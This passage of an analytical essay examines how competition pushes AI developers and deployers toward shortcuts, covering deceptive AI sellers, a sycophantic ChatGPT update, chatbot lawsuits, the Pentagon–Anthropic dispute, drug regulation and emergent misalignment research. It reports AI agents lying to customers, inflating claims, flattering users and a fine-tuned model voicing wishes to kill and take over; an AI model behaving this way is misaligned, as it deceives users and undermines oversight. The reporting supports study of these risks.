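Such a project would also be one more contestant. In the earlier example, if a public lab that puts only 20 percent of its resources into speed replaces one of three firms, the other two cut their share from 50 percent to 44, and the chance of doom falls from 25 percent to 20. If the same lab instead joins a race between two firms, they raise their share from 40 percent to 44 because they have another rival to beat, and the chance of doom stays at about 20 percent.

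## Shortcuts in marketing and consumer chatbots

Shops, political campaigns and influencers use AI to win purchases, votes and likes, while companies such as OpenAI compete for chatbot users. Shortcuts are easier to hide in this race for customers and attention than in work on protein structures. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure, but a shopper reading an AI-written product description or a teenager asking a chatbot for advice has no such score to check.

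These contests move quickly. A seller can rewrite a product page in seconds, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to one ChatGPT model in less than a year. Harm can take much longer to appear. A buyer may find out that a phone case isn't silicone when it arrives, but a voter may never check an invented statistic, and a chatbot can reinforce someone's delusion for months before their family notices.

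Shortcuts mostly hurt the people who see the marketing or use the chatbot. The company loses money only if customers leave, return products or sue. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing them.

Suppose 100 customers choose between two similar products, and a false claim raises one seller's sales from 50 to 56. At a profit of $10 per sale, the claim earns the seller an extra $60. If each return costs the seller $20, the claim is profitable only if fewer than three of the 56 buyers discover the truth and return the product. Sellers are therefore most tempted to make false claims when customers rarely notice the fault, or notice it too late to get any money back.

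### Training on what customers prefer

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a language model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. The study used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in three settings. The models turned Amazon descriptions of electronics products into sales pitches, candidates' biographies into short election speeches, and news articles into social media posts meant to attract likes. The instructions always required the models to stay faithful to their sources.

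The model wrote two versions of each item. An audience of twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read both versions, and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains it on the version most of the audience preferred and discards the other. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions.

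After training, the models competed against their original versions on new items, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for faults. In the table, "wins" is the share of audience choices that went to the trained model, so 50 percent means no improvement.

| Setting, fault and model | Flagged before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (wins 56.3%) | 2.60% (wins 55.9%) |
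| Sales, misrepresentation, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (wins 50.1%) | 1.27% (wins 50.5%) |
| Elections, disinformation, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (wins 54.2%) | 6.41% (wins 54.9%) |
| Elections, disinformation, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (wins 52.4%) | 7.23% (wins 53.0%) |
| Social media, disinformation, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (wins 52.8%) | 5.53% (wins 52.4%) |
| Social media, disinformation, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (wins 55.4%) | 4.79% (wins 57.5%) |

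El and Zou summarize the sales result as 6.3 percent more sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The sales figure is a gain of 6.3 percentage points, from 50 to 56.3 percent of choices, by a Llama model that had only 5.7 percent more misrepresentation. The deception figure is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand.

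The paper's election summary also mixes results from two models, pairing Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populist rhetoric. The social media figures all come from Qwen. After text feedback, its engagement rose 7.5 points, its disinformation nearly tripled, and it encouraged harmful behaviour 16.3 percent more often.

The 14 percent increase is also fragile because it comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged 2.54 percent of pitches both before and after training.

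Dishonesty also did not always increase with success. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half after rejection fine-tuning, but it won hardly any more customers. Llama won more likes on social media while inventing fewer numbers. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen versions, so some of the change could come from the extra training rather than the audience's preferences.

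The checks for faults are crude. The disinformation check only detects numbers that are missing from a text's source, so it misses false claims made in words. The populism check searches for phrases such as "take back", which a candidate can use without saying anything false. Human reviewers of 20 sales pitches agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of them and found no false alarms among the ten honest ones. But GPT-4o flagged so few pitches overall that a false-alarm rate of 2 percent would account for most of the flags, and a sample of ten honest pitches would usually not reveal a rate that low.

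The simulated audience was also odd, with members including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether members lived in a city. Populist language rose again, and so did misrepresentation in sales, by 18 percent on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

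Real people responded much like the simulated customers. When 38 people compared pitches by the original Llama and a version trained with text feedback, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2 percent of 925 choices, compared with 55.9 percent in the simulation. The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive. But nobody bought anything, so nobody could discover that a claim was false, return the product or write a negative review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims in ways that simulated users cannot.

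### The same incentive, different models

Later experiments suggest that the choice of model matters at least as much as the incentive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first had to show that it knew what the company owed the customer, such as a refund. It then received a business reason to deny the claim, but no instruction to lie. GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases.

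The same study partly contradicts El and Zou. Training that rewarded outcomes that favoured the company did not significantly increase lying, although training for honesty reduced it. The study tested training on only a few open models, so it could have missed an effect as small as the one El and Zou found in sales.

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, did no training. They had AI sellers compete over real programs that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram, ten for each site. In each of 19 rounds, the sellers could rewrite their programs' descriptions, and AI buyers then chose a program from the descriptions alone. The sellers were told only to get selected more often. Tang and colleagues had already run every program on every task, so they knew which claims were true.

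Sellers based on all five models began to advertise data that their programs mostly failed to return. With four models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers succeeded about as often as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the claims had no support in the sample output the seller had seen. Buyers' success on the Amazon tasks fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, which is hardly better than choosing at random. Buyers chose programs that could do almost nothing between a quarter and two-fifths of the time.

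All the sellers had the same reason to exaggerate, so the race alone cannot explain why one model exaggerated so much more than the others. In a shorter rerun, adding one sentence that asked for accurate claims made Gemini's exaggeration mild. A company can easily avoid many of these shortcuts by choosing a different model or writing better instructions.

Instructions to be honest don't always work. In a simulated market in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), sellers under competitive pressure invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings despite such instructions.

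Falling behind may matter less here than it does in models of races between states. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no sign that AI sellers with falling revenue sent more misleading messages. But the estimate is so imprecise that falling revenue could have more than doubled the odds of a misleading message or cut them by 70 percent.

### An update that users liked

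In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI has said that its automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good before the update. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users who got the new version with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

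The update also added a reward for user approval, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks the combination of this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The process resembles rejection fine-tuning in that both reinforce whatever the audience likes, though OpenAI also used many other signals. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

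The pursuit of approval explains the model's shift toward flattery better than haste does, and error explains why nobody stopped it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing test for flattery as a sign that the release was premature. But OpenAI mentions neither a deadline nor a rival, and more time would not have helped much unless the company had also tested for flattery or given more weight to its testers' doubts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which suggests that it had not wanted this much flattery, although by then the flattery was also hurting its reputation.

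The episode also showed that the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that harms a well-meaning user by agreeing too much could pass them. OpenAI promised to treat problems with honesty and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when users like the new version.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

Character.AI let people design chatbots with personalities and talk to them as companions. Families sued the company over the deaths of children who had used its chatbots, and in October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Kentucky sued anyway in January 2026, alleging that the company preyed on children and led them to harm themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

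The desire for engagement is a more likely explanation here than a rush to release. Kentucky's complaint criticizes the chatbots' human-like design, which also attracted many customers. A two-month delay for testing might have revealed the danger, but removing it could have meant giving up part of the product. Keeping a dangerous feature because it attracts customers is a different kind of shortcut from skipping a test to release sooner. The incentive to keep people talking could exist even if Character.AI had no rivals, though a company with rivals has more to lose if it alone limits its chatbots.

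Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion by investors, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the order of events does not prove it. Bankruptcy weakens the threat of damages, since a company cannot pay more than it owns.

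OpenAI has much more to lose. Florida sued it and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging negligence, product liability and deceptive business practices. Attorney General James Uthmeier said OpenAI and Altman had chosen "the AI race over the safety and security of kids" (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*). His office also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

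OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into its products, including parental tools and software that predicts a user's age. It added that pointing to this work "will not bring a child back", according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026).

The complaint's main evidence for a race seems to be financial. According to PPC Land, it traces the rise in OpenAI's valuation from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion, and claims that the company repeatedly put market share and capital ahead of safety. That much money gives a company a motive to hurry, but doesn't show that it skipped any particular precaution for that reason. The alleged warnings matter more, because if OpenAI's staff identified a danger and managers released the product anyway, the release is hard to explain as a simple mistake.

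On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. The suits rely on consumer protection law, but the states also object to AI agents that can hack, an issue closer to frontier development.

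OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI could be trying to deflect blame, but a company can also sincerely want a rule that binds its rivals, as Bueno de Mesquita pointed out about the AGI race.

If the states are right, the flattering update was an extreme version of something OpenAI wanted all along. OpenAI says that its guidelines discourage flattery and that the update slipped through. Internal records could help settle this by showing whether the company kept features it knew were harmful because they increased use. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that a separate investigation by several states, led by New York and California, covers user engagement as well as safeguards.

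The suits may already be changing the incentive. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they followed Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A settlement of that size could outweigh the revenue from a great deal of extra engagement. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that some companies had begun to change their practices in case of an investigation. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months after Florida sued, though it may have planned this before the suit.

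### When customers reward safety

Companies can profit from being careful if customers can recognize it. When sellers in the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) faced higher fees or heavy debts, warranties nearly eliminated deception and increased sellers' earnings. A warranty makes the seller pay for a false claim, much as returns do in the example of the 56 buyers. Warranties were less effective during a price war, so competition can weaken this protection too.

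Bad ratings can also help. Yang and colleagues found that AI sellers invented far fewer features when complaints lowered their ratings and sales. But this depended on reminding the sellers to reconsider what might have caused the loss. Just telling them about the rating system did not have the same effect. In Tang and colleagues' market, buyers had no ratings to consult and no memory of earlier purchases. Tang and colleagues suggest that the platform should show what each program has actually returned next to what its seller claims.

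A business that buys a chatbot is in a stronger position than an individual consumer because it can test the model on its own cases before signing and write penalties for failure into the contract. A chatbot company that wants business customers therefore has a commercial reason to prevent errors that would cost those customers money.

An airline doesn't want its chatbot to invent refunds, but it saves money when the chatbot wrongly refuses a refund that a passenger is owed. Its demand for a reliable product therefore protects passengers only where its interests match theirs. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* covers cases where those interests differ, and in such cases a business might prefer the less honest model.

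A good reputation can even make dishonesty more rewarding for a while. When the simulated customer in that study dealt with the 11 models that lied most readily, it caught 72 percent of the lies if it began with little trust in the agent and 32 percent if it began with a lot. Trusting customers check less, so a trusted airline could refuse more refunds before its passengers noticed.

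## Shortcuts in defence and biotechnology

Passengers who stop trusting an airline's chatbot can switch airlines. People who live near a military target have no such choice, and patients usually cannot tell a good drug from a bad one, so both groups depend on checks before use. Defence and biotechnology have nearly opposite rules for those checks. The American military does its own testing of the AI it buys and has ordered its staff to hurry, while a drug company must convince a regulator, which has no competitors, before it can sell a drug. But biotechnology developers are also racing to release AI models that predict or design proteins and genomes, and they don't have to convince a regulator first.

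| | Military AI | New drugs | Biological AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Companies for contracts, states for superiority | Drug companies | Universities, institutes and companies |
| Prize | Sales to the state; an advantage in war | Years of sales under patent | Citations, users and investment |
| Who suffers from a shortcut | Soldiers and civilians | Trial volunteers and patients | Mostly outsiders, if someone misuses a model |
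| Who checks before use | The buyer | An independent regulator | The developer, if anyone |

### A buyer that is also a state

Any customer can pay more for fast delivery, but a state can also relax the rules on testing, keep the results secret and punish a supplier that objects.

The Pentagon's stated reason for hurrying is fear of losing a lead over an enemy, as models of races between states would predict. In its AI strategy of January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who issued the strategy, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI to do what people intend, so he was openly accepting some danger.

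Under the strategy, the military wants to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and will make this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Officials must report monthly on how fast the leading projects are moving. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. Hegseth has called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

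Thirty days is very little time for a military whose certification could take more than a year. The thirty days start at public release, so the rule leaves less time for the checks that the military and its cloud providers run afterwards, but it doesn't pressure a lab to shorten its own tests.

An order to hurry does not prove that anyone skipped a test, and progress so far looks slower than the order called for. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for everyday AI use, on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes it as a service for tasks such as research and writing documents, cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined almost nine months later, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). One official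 complained in September that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems.

Secrecy makes it hard to know how carefully the military tests AI. The Intercept had to sue for documents on the contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the suit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Outsiders who cannot read the full contracts are unlikely to see the test results.

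The military has its own reasons to test weapons. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. An army loses people and battles when its weapons fail, so it wants them to be reliable. It has a weaker incentive to prevent mistakes that kill foreign civilians, who cannot vote in its country's elections and can rarely sue it.

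### Google's pledge on weapons

Suppliers can set their own limits, as Google once did. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Maven continued without Google, and the software company Palantir became a main contractor.

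On February 4, 2025, Google removed both promises from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Google signed its Pentagon contract that July.

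The $200 million contract alone does not explain the change well, since it was worth less than 0.1% of the roughly $350 billion in revenue that Google's parent company had in 2024. Google may have hoped for larger contracts later, or feared that its rivals would become the military's standard suppliers. Its leaders may also have believed the reason they gave. The pledge had kept Google out of weapons work, but Maven had continued without the company.

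### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic kept similar limits and faced much worse consequences. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used a government version of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms came to allow the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During talks in the autumn of 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

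Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical, but that today's AI is too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He said the Pentagon had declined an offer of joint research to make it more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

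Only the limit on weapons depends on how well the AI works. Better models and more testing could remove the reason for that limit, whereas more accurate AI would make mass surveillance more intrusive.

Hegseth thought the limits put soldiers in danger. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses, and said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary could sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

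Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and accused it of putting American lives at risk. Hegseth announced the label, told military contractors to end all business with the company, and wrote that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei had said the day before that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

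### What Anthropic's rivals did

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes limits on the same two uses, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI relies partly on technical protection. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. On March 2, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data.

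OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a message to his employees, then apologized for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Both companies' safeguards have weaknesses. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had no technical means to enforce its two limits. OpenAI can monitor use on its own system, but its contract bars the AI from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it signed.

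It is therefore unclear whether competition lowered the level of protection, but it did make Anthropic easier to replace. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work from Claude to other models, including all work on Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that relying on one model had been a mistake in any case, because the leading model changes every month.

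Using several suppliers protects the military if one falls behind, but it also weakens every supplier's limits. If three suppliers each have an 80 percent chance of insisting on a limit, the chance that all three insist is 51 percent. A buyer that needs just one to give way will get what it wants nearly half the time. Maven continued after losing Google in 2018 and Claude in 2026.

A supplier with something its rivals lack is in a stronger position. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for cyber defence, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model, although less than two months earlier Trump had ordered every agency to drop Anthropic's products.

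### The price of refusing

A company that refuses a customer's terms normally loses only that contract. The supply chain label made refusing cost well over the contract's value. Suppose a contract would bring a company $40 million in profit, but dropping a safeguard to get it would cost $60 million in departing staff and lost customers. The company is $20 million better off refusing. If the government can also take away $100 million of its other business, refusing leaves it $80 million worse off than accepting, so it drops the safeguard.

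Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, despite a loss it estimates at billions of dollars (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A company with less money, or with owners who cared less about the limits, might have given in. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, which suggests that a company can lose goodwill among its own staff by dropping a safeguard.

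Courts have disagreed about whether the government may penalize a company in this way. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She doubted that Hegseth really feared sabotage, because shortly before he had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

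Hegseth also imposed the label under a second, 2018 law, and an appeals court in Washington upheld that version 2–1 on September 25. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought Hegseth had acted because of a contract term he considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions on regulation. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

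The two courts also saw the danger to military operations differently. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The appeals majority worried about restrictions built into the model, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Both can be right, because a model can refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

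At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That supports testing every model thoroughly, but it is a poor reason to exclude one company, since the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. Thayer (2026) makes a better case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the Pentagon cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. This would justify buying from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not obviously justify telling contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

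On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent reported later that month that a bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

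The administration has meanwhile moved partway towards Anthropic's position on surveillance. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a memorandum of June 6 that bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of Americans. The ban doesn't cover the lawful purchase of personal records, which was Amodei's main example. The memorandum also gives the government more leverage over suppliers by letting it end contracts with those whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy.

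### A gate before sale

American drug companies could once legally sell a new drug without testing its safety or passing an outside check. In 1937, a Tennessee firm sold a liquid medicine without testing whether the solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it also required them to show that the drug worked.

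Today a company tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on a small group of people for safety, and then on hundreds or thousands of patients to see whether it helps them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

A drug company gains nothing by skipping a required trial, because it could not sell the drug without one. Running the trial doesn't make it fall behind its rivals either, since they have to run trials too. A frontier AI lab that delays a model for two months of tests can't be sure its rivals will have to do the same.

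In the 2020 race for a Covid vaccine, Russia approved its vaccine in August, after trials on 76 people and before a large trial had begun. A state institute had developed it, a state fund was promoting it, and its name, Sputnik V, recalled the space race. Nobody could have known at the time whether the vaccine worked. It probably did, although outside scientists questioned the data. In September, nine Western companies promised not to seek approval before large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. They still hurried in other ways. To save time without putting patients at risk, the American government paid for factories to start production before the results came in, accepting that the money might be wasted.

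The pledge was also in the companies' interest, because a faulty vaccine from one of them could have frightened people away from all the others. But FDA review made the pledge much easier to keep, since a company that broke it would still have had to persuade the agency.

Drug approval catches only the faults that trials can detect. Merck's painkiller Vioxx reached the American market in 1999, about five months after its rival Celebrex, and brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003 alone. Merck withdrew it in 2004, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. Once a drug is on sale, its maker's incentives look more like those of a chatbot company, which weighs current revenue against lawsuits that may come years later.

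### Haste before the gate

A company that cannot hurry through trials may hurry through the work before them. Suppose a company has a drug with a 20 percent chance of working, and a trial to find out whether it works costs $100 million. If the drug doesn't work, another six months of laboratory work would have a 50 percent chance of showing that before the trial. The extra work would save an average of $40 million in trial costs (80 percent × 50 percent × $100 million).

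The delay from more laboratory work would also let a rival reach the market first. If coming second would cost the company $300 million in sales, and the drug has a 20% chance of working, the delay costs $60 million on average. So the company skips the laboratory work, and volunteers may take a drug that more tests would have ruled out.

If the trial costs $200 million instead, the laboratory work saves $80 million, so the company does it. An expensive trial can therefore make companies more careful at earlier stages, because failing it costs them more. If the trial is cheap, they are more likely to use it to find their mistakes.

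Some of the work done before regulatory review is certainly careless. Begley and Ellis (2012), in *Raise Standards for Preclinical Cancer Research*, report that scientists at the drug company Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark studies and succeeded with only six. Begley and Ellis partly blame the pressure on academics to publish striking results. But academics would face that pressure even without a drug regulator, as Hill and Stein's protein researchers did, so regulatory review did not cause the haste there.

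*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) provides better evidence that requiring approval before sale affects companies' earlier decisions. A patent usually starts to run before the trials do, so a long trial uses up years of protected sales. Trials are shorter when patients are very ill, because researchers learn sooner whether a drug prolongs life. Companies and other researchers ran roughly twice as many trials for cancer that had spread as for cancer that had not. The bias was weaker where regulators accepted a measure of success that was available sooner than survival data. In this case, the approval requirement steers companies towards drugs they can test quickly, which leaves patients worse off but is not carelessness.

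The regulator can hurry too. The FDA has had deadlines for its reviews since 1992. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, even an independent checker with no product in the race can take shortcuts.

AI has so far mostly sped up the search for drugs before trials begin. This could send more weak candidates into trials, but early results don't suggest that it has. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished a first safety trial, of which 21 had passed. In the next phase, four of ten succeeded, which is about the usual rate. The numbers are small, and companies may have tested their best candidates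 first.

The approval requirement removes most of the profit from selling an untested drug. The claim that it makes developers rush the earlier stages instead is only partly right, because they were already rushing those stages to some extent, and an expensive trial can discourage them from doing so.

### Models that anyone can download

The FDA reviews drugs, not the AI models that help find them. Developers don't need approval from any American regulator to release a biological AI model. A 2023 order by President Biden required them to report very large ones to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An order of June 2, 2026, lets developers of the most advanced AI systems voluntarily submit them for government review before release.

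AI models for biology can help scientists find new medicines, but some could also help people cause harm. Developers mostly compete for users and scientific credit, and an open release brings more of both. In May 2024, Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, but did not release the code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, partly because they could not check the results. Other groups rushed to build open versions, and Google DeepMind released the code for academic use that November. It had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold the code, since a sister company uses the technology to find drugs. But a developer that withheld a model purely for safety would face the same protests and imitators.

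The research group Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological AI models in early 2025 and found that 3 percent, or about 11, had any safeguards. That figure exaggerates the neglect, because many of the models could do little harm and may not need safeguards. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), a later study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, examined 57 leading tools more closely. It placed 13 of them in its category of highest concern, and eight of those were fully open. This is more worrying than the 3 percent figure, because these were the tools that most needed protection.

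A few developers have left out data as a precaution, even though they didn't have to. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained its genome model Evo 2 without data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The company EvolutionaryScale filtered some data on viruses and toxins from the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

Leaving out data is also one of the less burdensome precautions. Scientists who study plant enzymes or human genes lose little, so the developer keeps most of its users and its credit, though vaccine researchers lose more. The protection is limited because people can download an open model and train it further. The developer also cannot recall the model, whereas Merck could stop selling Vioxx.

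The closest thing to a checkpoint comes after the AI model, at the companies that make DNA to order. An AI model can produce only a design, which someone has to turn into physical material before it can hurt anyone. Since 2009, members of an industry consortium have screened both orders and customers. But these companies also compete, screening costs money, and customers who dislike the questions can look for a supplier that asks fewer. A rule that covered every supplier would therefore cost the careful ones less than screening when their competitors don't.

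## Spillover through shared models, budgets and staff

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell AI products and also build the most capable models, partly with the same software, chips and people. A shortcut in one of their products could therefore affect the next frontier model. By contrast, a company that makes DNA to order doesn't train frontier models, so skipping a check on a customer has no effect on those models.

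### How one bad habit spreads through a model

A language model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for every task, so training it to do one thing badly can change how it does other things. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. Afterwards, the model also gave alarming answers on subjects unrelated to programming, saying for example that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world.

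The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because its behaviour on them was interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance, and this lower figure is the fairer one.

When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect on other subjects nearly vanished. The damage therefore seems to come from training a model to mislead people who trust it, not from the faulty code itself.

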